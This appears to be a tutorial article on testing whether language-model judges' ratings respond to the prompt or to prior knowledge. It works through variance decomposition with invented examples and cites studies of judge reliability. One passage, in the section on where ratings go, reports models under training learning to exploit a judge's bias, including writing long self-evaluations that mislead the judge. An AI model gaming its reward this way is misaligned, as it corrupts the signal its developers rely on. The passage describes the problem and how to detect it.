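# Do a language model's ratings follow the prompt or what the model already knew? How to test it

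## What a rating can depend on

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then chooses one. Because language models can follow written instructions, developers and researchers now use them to rate things such as student essays, chatbot answers, political speeches, single words, companies and people. A model used this way is a *judge*, and the thing it rates is the *item*. The *prompt* is the text a user sends to the model, and it normally names a *criterion*, the quality to rate, such as clarity or politeness.

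The user wants a score that reflects the criterion, but the judge starts with a lot of information that the user did not supply. A low score for clarity may reflect unclear sentences, or it may mostly reflect a general impression that would have led to a low score on any criterion, and the user can't tell which from the score alone.

### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents the basic set-up as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item, $C$ is everything else in the prompt, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. Besides a bare criterion, $C$ may include a *rubric*, which is a written criterion with a description of what earns each score. It may also include a *reference answer*, which the prompt tells the judge to treat as correct, or a *scenario*, which is the situation or purpose to assume when rating. The verdict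 can be a score for one item, a choice between two or a ranking of several. Some judges also return an explanation or advice on how to improve the item (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*).

GABRIEL, the software that Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer built for *GPT as a measurement tool* (2026), is a typical case. It sends a model the same rating prompt for thousands of texts, and the model scores each text from 0, where the quality is absent, to 100, where the text fully expresses it. A passage from a Barack Obama speech about Sputnik and the moon landing scored 90 for optimism about technology and 20 for focus on foreign policy. A Harry Truman passage about the Kremlin scored 2 for optimism about technology and 91 for focus on foreign policy. The ranking of the two passages reverses when the criterion changes, as a user would hope.

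The remaining letter in the formula, $J$, is the model. Its *prior knowledge* is whatever it brings from training rather than from the prompt. Papers often call the factual part *parametric knowledge*, because it is stored in the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten models on rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity and on marking answers right or wrong. The choice of model was the largest source of variation across both tasks. In the marking task, detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, while switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

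### One example, two questions

Suppose a user asks a judge to rate four objects for usefulness: a wool blanket, a knife, a gold watch and a novel. In one prompt the user is spending a freezing night outdoors, and in the other the user needs to raise cash quickly. For the cold night, most people would put the blanket first, the knife somewhere below it (it can cut branches for a shelter) and the watch near the bottom. For quick cash, they would put the watch first and rank the blanket lower.

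The judge's eight ratings can vary in several ways. If the watch scores high in both scenarios and the novel scores low in both, the difference is an *item effect*, which depends on the object and not on the prompt. If all four objects score two points lower when the user needs cash, the drop is a *prompt effect*, a shift shared by all the items. If the blanket and the watch trade places, the change is a *prompt-by-item interaction*, meaning that the new prompt changed which items score higher. Simple arithmetic on the table of ratings gives the size of each effect. A change in leniency like the one above can be purely a prompt effect, so it does not by itself show that the wording changed how the items compare.

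A judge's ratings also vary from run to run, so the user needs to know the *repeat agreement*, which is how often the judge gives the same rating when given the same prompt again. Without it, the user could mistake a random two-point difference for an effect of the scenario.

So far the question has been whether ratings vary with the prompt or the item. People often confuse this with the question of where the item's influence comes from. Changing the prompt and comparing scores can answer the first question but cannot, on its own, answer the second, which is partly about how the model came to be as it is. If the watch gets a 9 in both scenarios, the user learns that the scenario did not change the watch's rating, but not why.

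A large item effect does not prove that the judge relied on prior knowledge, because an item can deserve similar scores on several criteria. An essay with muddled paragraphs, broken grammar and invented facts deserves low scores for organisation, grammar and accuracy, and a careful teacher who had never heard of the author or topic would give all three. Similarly, a used bus ticket in place of the novel should score near zero for both the cold night and cash.

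However, a *halo*, in which one general impression of an item spreads to its ratings on separate criteria, produces much the same pattern. For example, a teacher who dislikes an essay's handwriting might mark down its argument. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which judges mixed up criteria such as fluency and relevance. A table in which the same essays come last in every column fits either explanation. To tell the two apart, the test needs items whose rank should change, like the blanket and the watch.

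### Where the item's share comes from

A model's training has two broad stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, the corpus. In *later training* (many papers say post-training), developers adjust the model using example answers and people's or other models' preferences between answers. Either stage can raise or lower the score the model gives a particular item.

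Some of the item's share may depend on little from either training stage beyond the ability to read. For example, a model may give an essay a low rating because the text is muddled. A fair reading of the item is the least worrying source of an item effect, and for long texts it may well be the largest.

The prompt gives only a name for each of the four objects, so the judge has to rely on general world knowledge, such as that wool is warm and that gold sells. Asirvatham and colleagues ran an extreme version of this. They gave the model a country and a year, such as the United States in 1823, and asked it to rate qualities such as freedom of the press. Although the prompt contained no evidence, the ratings from OpenAI's gpt-5 correlated at about 0.71 with experts' scores across 21 political measures. Using prior knowledge is not a defect here, because the task can't be done without it.

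For questions with one right answer, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the dependence into a formula. They model a judge without a reference answer as something that solves the question itself and then approves any answer matching its own. Let $c$ be the chance that its solution is right and $k$ the number of possible answers. It approves a right answer with probability $c$. If its errors fall evenly on the wrong options, it approves a given wrong answer with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

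$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right).$$

With four options and $c = 0.7$, this gives 0.8. With $c = 0.25$, which is pure guessing, it gives 0.5, and the scores are worthless. In the paper's measurements, judges did no better than chance on research mathematics but were usable on factual questions and graduate science. The model has a narrow scope, as the paper acknowledges, because a rubric, outside evidence or a quick check of units can make grading easier than solving. Within that scope, a judge with less prior knowledge grades less accurately.

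World knowledge is easy to confuse with a *corpus association*, a link between words that the model learned because they occur together in its training text. "Blanket" and "cold night" often appear together, so an association would give the blanket a high score even if the model made no use of the fact that wool insulates. A snow globe would help tell the two apart, because many texts mention it alongside winter but it doesn't keep anyone warm. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found a similar effect when comparing the probabilities that models give to possible and impossible events. Models were worse at giving the possible event the higher probability when the word that made the other event impossible was more closely related in meaning to the context than its counterpart in the possible event. The study measured raw sentence probabilities, though, and a judge answering an explicit question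 may do better.

A model's rating may also come from human ratings it memorised in training. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated words on 14 scales for which psychologists had already collected human scores, in one case for 37,056 words with at least 25 raters each. If such a table was in the training data, a model could in principle return the human average for a word without assessing it. The presence of test items or their published ratings in the training data is called *contamination*. Contamination makes such recall possible but does not show that it happened, and Asirvatham and colleagues rightly distinguish having memorised a label from using it. The distinction matters in practice because a memorised score does not help a model rate a new word.

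Preferences are the last source, and the usual suspect is later training, which rewards the kinds of answer that people like. A judge may then favour text of that kind whatever the criterion. One sign would be a link between its scores and *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and low values mean familiar or predictable text. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, compared perplexity with prompts of increasing detail for this reason.

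Bias in ratings can also come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models on the scores. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found the same split in the pretrained models. When they trained their own pair on about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed early on but did not close. With another dataset, it seemed to take roughly 100,000 preferences or more to reduce the gap substantially. These were small models scoring single words, so the figures may not apply to a large model judging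 essays.

The same experiments show that a model can inherit a preference and still respond to the prompt. When the question was changed to ask about the *worst* thing ever, the difference between the two families reversed for words about love and friendship and for words about success and ability, as it should if the ratings follow the prompt. For words about authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference stayed in the same direction.

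So prior knowledge is a problem only when the prompt gives a reason to change the rating and the rating doesn't change. The watch's price is relevant when the user needs cash, but should count for very little in the snow. A reference answer is an even clearer reason to change a rating, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that judges tend to favour their own parametric knowledge when it conflicts with the reference.

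### Why agreement with human raters does not settle it

The standard way to check a judge is to correlate its scores with people's. Suppose the user collects human ratings of the four objects for the freezing night only. A judge that ranks the objects blanket, knife, watch, novel in every scenario might match those ratings perfectly, and the correlation would not show that its ranking ignores the scenario.

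Real validation studies have the same gap. Measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with what scores mean, separates *reliability* (the scores are stable) from *validity* (the scores reflect the intended quality). Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers studying judges have relied on one kind of validity, correlation with an accepted measure, without asking what that measure captures. Their example is SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies gave judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. If a judge matches the annotators after reading a different definition, the wording of the definition is unlikely to be the reason.

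Surface features can also reproduce human verdicts. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that used only features such as length, punctuation and short runs of characters. On MT-Bench, where people voted between pairs of chatbot answers, these predictors matched 67.4% of the votes, compared with 50% for guessing. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, they reached 62.4%. Agreement well above those levels is still informative, but it does not show which criterion the judge applied. The researchers also could not rule out that the human voters were partly voting for length.

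The same team then edited scientific claims and asked seven judges whether each claim went further than its evidence. Some edits, such as changing the formatting, did not affect the correct verdict. Others, such as deleting "may", changed it. Three human annotators confirmed which edits were which. With the judges set to be comparably stable, they kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the second kind, at 56.1%. A judge's stability is therefore not proof that it tracks the quality in question. All seven judges were small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better. The experiment held the criterion fixed and changed the item, so it does not measure whether judges follow a new criterion.

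Agreement among judges is even weaker evidence. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three model judges rating comprehensiveness agreed with one another at 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Three human annotators agreed at 0.09. Each judge correlated only weakly with the human average, between 0.16 and 0.33. Because the humans agreed so little, their average is an unreliable standard, and the low correlations are not entirely due to the judges. Shared training is an obvious possible source of the judges' agreement.

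Asirvatham and colleagues are more optimistic about model judges, but they accept the distinction. Of 23 measures, gpt-5 matched the human consensus better than individual raters did on 13, about equally well on 7, and worse on 3. They call this accuracy, and they test separately for directness, which is whether the score depends on the relevant content of the text. One test removes all environmental content from a text and checks whether its "pro-environment" rating falls. They conclude that their ratings are both accurate and direct, but the evidence for directness comes from the edited texts, not from the agreement with human raters.

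### Where the ratings go

Benchmarks use judges to score models on work with no single right answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes HealthBench, in which experts wrote the rubrics for grading medical responses. If a judge rewarded general polish instead of applying those rubrics, the ranking would favour fluent models over medically careful ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, concludes that judges do not reliably apply rubrics as formal decision rules. In studies of predicting diagnosis codes, judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones, which inflated estimates of the models' performance.

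In training, the judge's score becomes the reward that a model learns to increase, so a criterion the judge ignores can affect what the model learns as well as the reported results. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Training raises the sum, so the model learns to raise the bias if that is easier than improving quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that wrote long evaluations of their own answers, which misled the judge. To detect such problems, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family every 20 training steps. A constant difference between the two scores may be harmless bias, but a growing one suggests that the model is learning to exploit the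 training judge's bias.

Researchers also use ratings as data. If a political scientist asks a judge to rate how environmentalist each speech is, and the judge in effect rates how left-wing it is, any later finding that left-wing speakers care more about the environment would be partly an artefact of the ratings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often model-made labels of all kinds lead to wrong conclusions, using 13 million annotations, 18 models and 37 social-science tasks. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts, and neither accurate labelling nor careful prompting removed it.

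## Crossing prompts with items and dividing up the variance

To measure how far ratings depend on the prompt, a tester can have the judge rate every item under every prompt several times. Statisticians call this a *crossed* design, and each pairing of one prompt with one item is a *cell*. With four objects as items and two scenarios as prompts, there are eight cells, and three runs of each give 24 ratings. Every cell needs ratings, because if the judge rated the blanket only for the cold night and the watch only for cash, the tester couldn't tell whether the object or the scenario had caused the difference in scores.

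### The model and its sums of squares

The standard model treats each rating as a sum of five parts:

$$y_{pir} = \mu + \alpha_p + \beta_i + (\alpha\beta)_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pir}$$

The left side is the rating of item $i$ under prompt $p$ on run $r$. The parts are:

- $\mu$, the overall average;
- $\alpha_p$, the prompt effect, which is the average under prompt $p$ minus $\mu$;
- $\beta_i$, the item effect, which is the average of item $i$ minus $\mu$;
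- $(\alpha\beta)_{pi}$, the prompt-by-item interaction, which is what remains of the cell's average after subtracting $\mu$ and both effects;
- $\varepsilon_{pir}$, the noise, which is the gap between a single run and the average of its cell.

To find the size of each part, the tester adds up squared distances between averages. Write $\bar{y}$ for the average of all ratings, $\bar{y}_p$ for the average under one prompt, $\bar{y}_i$ for the average of one item and $\bar{y}_{pi}$ for the average of one cell. With $P$ prompts, $I$ items and $R$ runs, the sums of squares are

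$$\begin{aligned}
SS_{\text{prompt}} &= IR\sum_p (\bar{y}_p-\bar{y})^2\\
SS_{\text{item}} &= PR\sum_i (\bar{y}_i-\bar{y})^2\\
SS_{\text{interaction}} &= R\sum_{p,i} (\bar{y}_{pi}-\bar{y}_p-\bar{y}_i+\bar{y})^2\\
SS_{\text{noise}} &= \sum_{p,i,r} (y_{pir}-\bar{y}_{pi})^2
\end{aligned}$$

If every cell holds the same number of ratings, these four add up to the total, which is the sum of squared distances between each rating and the overall average. Dividing each by the total gives its share of the variation.

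### Two invented judges

Here are two invented judges, each with one rating per cell.

| | Judge X, cold night | Judge X, cash | Judge Y, cold night | Judge Y, cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Knife | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Watch | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Novel | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Judge X's ratings average 4 overall and 4 in each scenario, so the prompt sum of squares is 0. The objects average 4.5, 4.5, 4 and 3. Their squared distances from 4 add up to 1.5, and each object has two ratings, so the item sum of squares is 3. The total sum of squares for all eight ratings is 40, which leaves 37 for the interaction. The tester can check this by adding up the squared distances of the ratings from their object's average. The blanket's two ratings lie 2.5 above and 2.5 below its average, so it contributes 12.5. The knife contributes 4.5, the watch 18 and the novel 2.

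Judge Y averages 4.5 in both scenarios, so the prompt sum is again 0. The total is 14, with 12 from the items and 2 from the interaction. The interaction makes up 92.5% of Judge X's variation and about 14% of Judge Y's.

Each judge's average rating is the same in every scenario, so comparing only the averages would miss how strongly Judge X responded to the scenario. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which compares three prompting strategies, therefore uses all the variance terms, including the interactions between prompt and model, to support its claim that prompts mattered little.

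The reverse would happen if the tester added "mark generously" to the cold-night prompt and Judge Y raised every score by one, from 5, 6, 5, 2 to 6, 7, 6, 3. Of the total of 20 for these two prompts, items account for 18, the prompt for 2 and the interaction for 0. The judge followed the instruction but ranked the objects in the same order. The shift makes no difference to a user who only wants to know which object is best, but a user who keeps everything that scores 6 or more would now keep three objects instead of one.

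An interaction can also occur without any change in ranking. If a judge gives four items 9, 7, 3 and 1 under one prompt and 7, 6, 4 and 3 under another, the ranking is identical, but the gaps are half as large under the second prompt. The interaction comes to 5 out of a total of 50, a 10% share that is not far below Judge Y's, so the rankings are worth checking as well as the shares.

### Why one run is not enough

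Judge Y's interaction of 2 may just be noise. With one rating per cell, the cell average equals the rating, so the noise sum is always zero and any actual noise is counted in the interaction.

The tester can't tell from one run of Judge Y whether the small differences between scenarios are repeatable. If a second run gives the same eight ratings, they are. But if each object's two scores swap, so that the blanket gets 4 for the cold night and 5 for cash, every object has the same average over the two runs in both scenarios. The interaction then falls to 0 and the noise sum is 4.

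The general rule uses *mean squares*. A mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent differences that go into it. The interaction has $(I-1)(P-1)$ degrees of freedom and the noise has $IP(R-1)$. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the values to expect on average:

$$E[MS_{\text{interaction}}] = \sigma^2_{\varepsilon} + R\,\sigma^2_{\alpha\beta}, \qquad E[MS_{\text{noise}}] = \sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$$

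Here $\sigma^2_{\varepsilon}$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma^2_{\alpha\beta}$ is the variance of the interaction. Subtracting the noise mean square from the interaction mean square and dividing by $R$ gives an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\alpha\beta}$. With a single run, the noise has zero degrees of freedom, so there is no noise mean square to subtract. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) state in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that the highest-order interaction in their essay-scoring design includes the residual.

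A single run can still rule out some explanations. Judge Y's interaction mean square is 2/3, which noise alone would produce if its standard deviation were about 0.8 points. Judge X's is 37/3, which would require noise with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

Real judges are noisy enough for this to matter. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on one task 56% did. The paired answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes such flips more likely. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first, so some of the flips may be due to order rather than chance. Switching to a second template with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

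Repeats can also fail without anyone noticing. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran each rating three times, but the service supplying the models initially returned stored replies in 99.8% of the repeated cells, so the measured noise was zero. Anand caught this because the calls carried response identifiers. Someone who didn't check for stored replies could conclude that the judge was perfectly consistent.

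Too few repeats make judges look more sensitive to wording than they are, and the error is larger for noisier judges. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, worked out its size for judges that choose between two answers. They define the prompt effect as the average squared distance between the distribution of verdicts under one prompt and the average distribution over all prompts. With $K$ prompts, both orders of the answers and $R$ calls per cell, the uncorrected estimate is too high by

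$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

on average, where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the chance that two calls with identical input disagree. For one Qwen model with 48 prompts and four calls per cell, that chance was 0.354. The excess was therefore about 0.043, almost four times the corrected prompt effect of 0.011.

The correction replaces squared frequencies with the rate at which two separate calls in the same cell agree, which can be calculated from as few as two calls per cell. Feng and colleagues tested it by giving a judge byte-identical prompts and treating them as different, so the true effect of the prompt was zero. The uncorrected estimate was 0.041 and the corrected one was −0.005. In a comparison on 50 items, a Qwen judge looked more sensitive to prompts than a Gemma judge before the correction and less sensitive after it.

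Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, reduces the noise but can also change the prompt effect being measured. When Feng and colleagues lowered it to zero, the Qwen judge's repeated calls disagreed far less, with $U_{\text{call}}$ falling from 0.354 to 0.006, but its corrected prompt effect rose from 0.011 to 0.054. The uncorrected estimate stayed at 0.055 because the excess from noise shrank as the real effect grew. One explanation is that a prompt that previously made one answer slightly more likely now produces that answer every time.

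A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on wording. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that always gives the same score for the same prompt but changes it when the wording changes. Repeating one prompt shows no variation. Crossing 210 responses with three wordings reveals the effect, but imprecisely. The estimated wording variance averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across simulated studies.

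### New meaning or new wording

Suppose the prompt and its interactions account for 40% of the variation in a judge's ratings. Whether this is good depends on how the prompts differ. If the situation in the prompt changes from a cold night to a need for cash, the ratings should change too, because a good rating now means something different. Replacing "useful" with "helpful" should change almost nothing, so variation across such prompts is error.

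| | Prompts differ in meaning | Prompts differ only in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Large interaction | The ratings respond to the prompt, rightly or wrongly | The ratings depend on irrelevant phrasing |
| Small interaction | The judge may be ignoring the prompt, or the items may deserve the same ranking | The ratings are stable |

It is not always obvious which kind of change a tester has made. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, make only very small edits: typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They treat a reordered rubric or a new framing as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Their statistical model has separate cut-off points between scores for each version of the prompt, but assumes that each item has a single underlying quality across all versions. That assumption is sensible for typos but would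 be wrong for the blanket and the watch, because their usefulness depends on the scenario.

In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) had eleven open models read 189 interviews and rate eight symptoms of depression. Lin combined the models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Lin points out that three of the five instructions changed the rating policy as well as the wording. One of them told the model to rate any symptom that the interview did not mention as absent.

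With a fixed cut-off for flagging people, this instruction changed a median of 21% of decisions. Much of that was a shared shift towards lower scores. When Lin had every rater flag the same number of people, so that only the ranking counted, the instruction changed 14%. Lin also reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all". The reversal has no clinical meaning, but it changed 20% of decisions at the fixed cut-off. It changed 21% when every rater flagged the same number of people, so it affected the ranking more than the instruction did. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning, so stronger models may be less sensitive to such changes.

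*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of variation in one design. Thirteen open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, filled in personality questionnaires while playing a character described in the prompt. Changing the character should change the answers. The study crossed five characters with five equivalent versions of each of four other components: the wording of the character description, the task instruction, the wording of the question and the symbols for the answer options (1 to 5, for example, or A to E).

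They measured how far the distribution of answers moved between prompts. On the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire with a five-point scale, two prompts with the same meaning typically gave answers about half a step to a full step apart. For most models, the task instruction and the answer symbols moved the answers further than paraphrasing the character or the question did. The researchers then calculated what they call the artifact share, the part of the explained variation that comes from the four components that should not matter:

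$$\text{artifact share} = \frac{\text{sum of the four wording and format components}}{\text{that sum} + \text{character component}}$$

This share was above 50% for most models and most questions. Larger models followed the character more closely, but even at 14 billion parameters, some questions stayed above 50%.

The 55% artifact share compares the combined influence of four components with that of one, the character. If all five had equal influence, the share would be 80%, so at 55% the character could still be the largest single influence. The researchers acknowledge that the character descriptions may have contained little about the traits in the questionnaire, in which case the model had little relevant information to base its answers on. The artifact share also leaves out interactions between components, which accounted for much of the variation. Still, someone who had tried only one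 instruction and one set of symbols could not have known how much those choices mattered.

The same idea works for judges. A tester can write three versions of the cold-night prompt and three of the cash prompt, then have the judge rate all four objects twice under each, for a total of 48 ratings. If the blanket and the watch trade places between scenarios, and their ratings change much more between scenarios than between versions of the same scenario, the change comes from the scenario rather than the phrasing.

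### Generalizability theory and Messing's study

Researchers in educational testing have long divided up variance in this way. The full form of the method is *generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. It distinguishes the *object of measurement*, such as a pupil, from the *facets*, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the examiner or the question. A G-study (generalizability study) first estimates how much variance each source contributes. A D-study (decision study) then uses those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, such as one with more examiners.

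Examiners disagreeing about which pupils are better is a nuisance, so the theory counts the interaction between pupil and examiner as error. When items take the place of pupils and a single prompt takes the place of a single examiner, the standard coefficient for rankings is

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}$$

where noise, if there is only one run, sits inside the interaction. This is a reasonable score for a judge whose prompts differ only in wording. For prompts that differ in meaning it gives the wrong answer. On the ratings above, Judge Y scores 0.71. Judge X scores zero, because the estimated item variance comes out negative and the convention is to treat it as zero. The judge that follows the scenario looks worthless, and the one that barely responds looks fairly reliable.

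Messing applies the theory to judges under the name *Total Evaluation Error*. In one demonstration, Messing took 36 prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, three from each of 12 hazard categories such as hate speech and self-harm, and collected responses from four chatbots. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt with its response. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every item as safe or unsafe, eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 calls cost about $12.

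With more than one judge, the statistical model has more terms, the most important being the item-by-judge interaction. This is large when judges disagree about *which* responses are safe, not when some judges are just stricter overall. It accounted for 43.9% of the variance. Repeat noise made up about 28%, and differences between items within a hazard category about 18%. Wording contributed under 5%, nearly all of it from the item-by-wording interaction (4%), and temperature contributed very little. Leaving out any one judge gave an item-by-judge share of between 33% and 45%, so the interaction was not due to a single unusual judge.

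Messing also had the judges assess political ideology in 150 responses, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two options. The table gives the main shares of the variance as percentages. It omits smaller terms and, for the two-option version, the roughly 21% that comes from differences in how the judges leaned overall.

| Source of variance | Safety, safe or unsafe | Ideology, 1 to 5 | Ideology, choice of two |
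|---|---|---|---|
| Items within a category | 18 | 72 | 13 |
| Item by judge | 44 | 13 | 30 |
| Repeat noise | 28 | 9 | 31 |
| Item by wording | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The D-study for safety uses these shares to estimate how changes to the design would affect the variance of the overall safety rate. Doubling the number of items would cut that variance by 38.7%, while relying on a single judge would increase it by 106%. More repeats would barely reduce it. Messing concludes that money is better spent on items and judges than on improving the prompt.

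All five wordings stated the same criterion. One was the original instruction, and a Claude model wrote the other four as paraphrases of it. A judge that follows the criterion perfectly should give the same answers to all five, so the small wording effect of 4% is a good sign, not proof that judges ignore their instructions. To test whether judges follow the criterion, a tester would have to change it, perhaps by asking whether the response is polite instead of safe, and see whether different responses rank highest.

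The 44% also does not show that the judges ignored the criterion. They may have read the same definition of safety differently, or brought different ideas of safety from training. In either case, averaging over several judges makes the overall rate more precise but, as Messing notes, does not reduce a bias they all share.

### What changes the shares

Each share is a fraction of a total that depends on which items the tester chooses. Suppose Judge X also rates a fur coat, which is warm and sells well, 7 in both scenarios and a used bus ticket 1 in both. The interaction sum is still 37, but the item sum rises from 3 to 39. The item share rises from 7.5% to 51%, although the judge's ratings of the original four objects are unchanged.

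Zhu found the same problem with a common reliability coefficient for checklists. In simulations where the judge's error rate was fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the responses differed in quality. Anand, who compares AI systems rather than single answers, reports a similar effect. When the comparison included only ten current frontier models, which are more alike, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of four item sets.

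A tester should therefore report the sums of squares or variances, not just percentages. In Messing's follow-up with other judges, the item-by-judge share on 24 safety items was 23.8% for the original three judges and 60.6% for three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Messing takes this to mean that stronger judges disagree more about which items are safe. That may be right, but the share would also rise if the other sources of variation shrank, and percentages alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

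The choice of prompts matters just as much. Messing calls the wording effect a lower bound because paraphrases from one model may be more alike than instructions written by different researchers. In a test of whether a judge responds to a prompt's meaning, two scenarios that barely differ, such as a freezing night and a chilly evening, would make any judge look unresponsive because they call for nearly the same ranking.

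Ceilings can hide an interaction altogether. Suppose we only see Judge X's scores as pass or fail, with a pass for 2 or more. All eight ratings become passes except the watch on the cold night. The interaction share drops from 92.5% to 43%, and the blanket's fall from 7 to 2 disappears because both scores pass. Messing's safety items have the same problem. The judges labelled 94% of them safe and were unanimous about most, so the few disputed items determine the result. When Messing refitted the data on a log-odds scale, which gives much more weight to small differences near 100%, the item-by-judge share rose from 44% to 87%. It was the largest term on both scales, but neither percentage is the single correct measure of disagreement. It helps to choose items that score near the middle of the scale and to keep the full range of scores.

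### How much interaction is right

A large interaction shows that the ratings changed with the prompt, but not that they changed correctly. If Judge X's two columns were swapped, putting the watch at the top for the freezing night and the blanket near the bottom, all the sums of squares would be the same. The tester therefore also needs a benchmark for how each item's rating should change with the prompt.

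One way to set a target for the interaction's share is to have people rate the same objects. Suppose a panel gives the blanket 8 for the cold night and 3 for cash, the knife 6 and 3, the watch 1 and 8, and the novel 1 and 2. The total sum of squares is 60, with 18 from items and 42 from the interaction, so the target for these objects is 70%. Judge X's 92.5% is too high by this standard, mainly because the judge rates the novel too generously.

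Comparing the interaction terms one by one is more informative. These are the values for the cold night, and those for cash are the same with the sign reversed.

| | Panel | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket | +2.5 | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Knife | +1.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |
| Watch | −3.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Novel | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Let $h_i$ be the panel's value for an object and $j_i$ the judge's. The slope

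$$b = \frac{\sum_i j_i h_i}{\sum_i h_i^2}$$

is 1 if the judge's ratings move as far as the panel's and in the same direction, 0 if they do not follow the panel at all, and negative if they go the wrong way. Judge X gets 0.93 and Judge Y gets 0.19. Judge X with its columns reversed would get −0.93. Judge Y turns out to move every object in the right direction, only about a fifth as far as it should (provided its small interaction is not just noise). The panel must be large enough for its own averages to be stable, since noise in $h_i$ pulls the slope towards zero and makes every judge look less responsive.

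*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) made a simpler comparison with people by rewording scenarios in ways that changed their meaning and measuring how far the ratings moved. Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4's by 0.42 and Llama-3.1's by 1.18. These are old models, and the study changed the item instead of the criterion. An average of absolute changes also mixes common shifts with interactions and ignores direction. That matters here because Llama-3.1's ratings moved more than GPT-4's, but on quite different scenarios from the ones that moved people's ratings.

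The other option is to build a set of items for which you know in advance which ratings should change between prompts. For the cold-night and cash prompts, the set would include objects that should swap places, like the blanket and the watch, and objects that should stay where they are, like the fur coat and the bus ticket. A judge that reshuffles its scores whenever the prompt changes would move both kinds.

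## Removing parts of the prompt

A tester who has only one rubric can delete parts of it and see whether the ratings change. If deleting a criterion barely changes the ratings, they depended little on that criterion.

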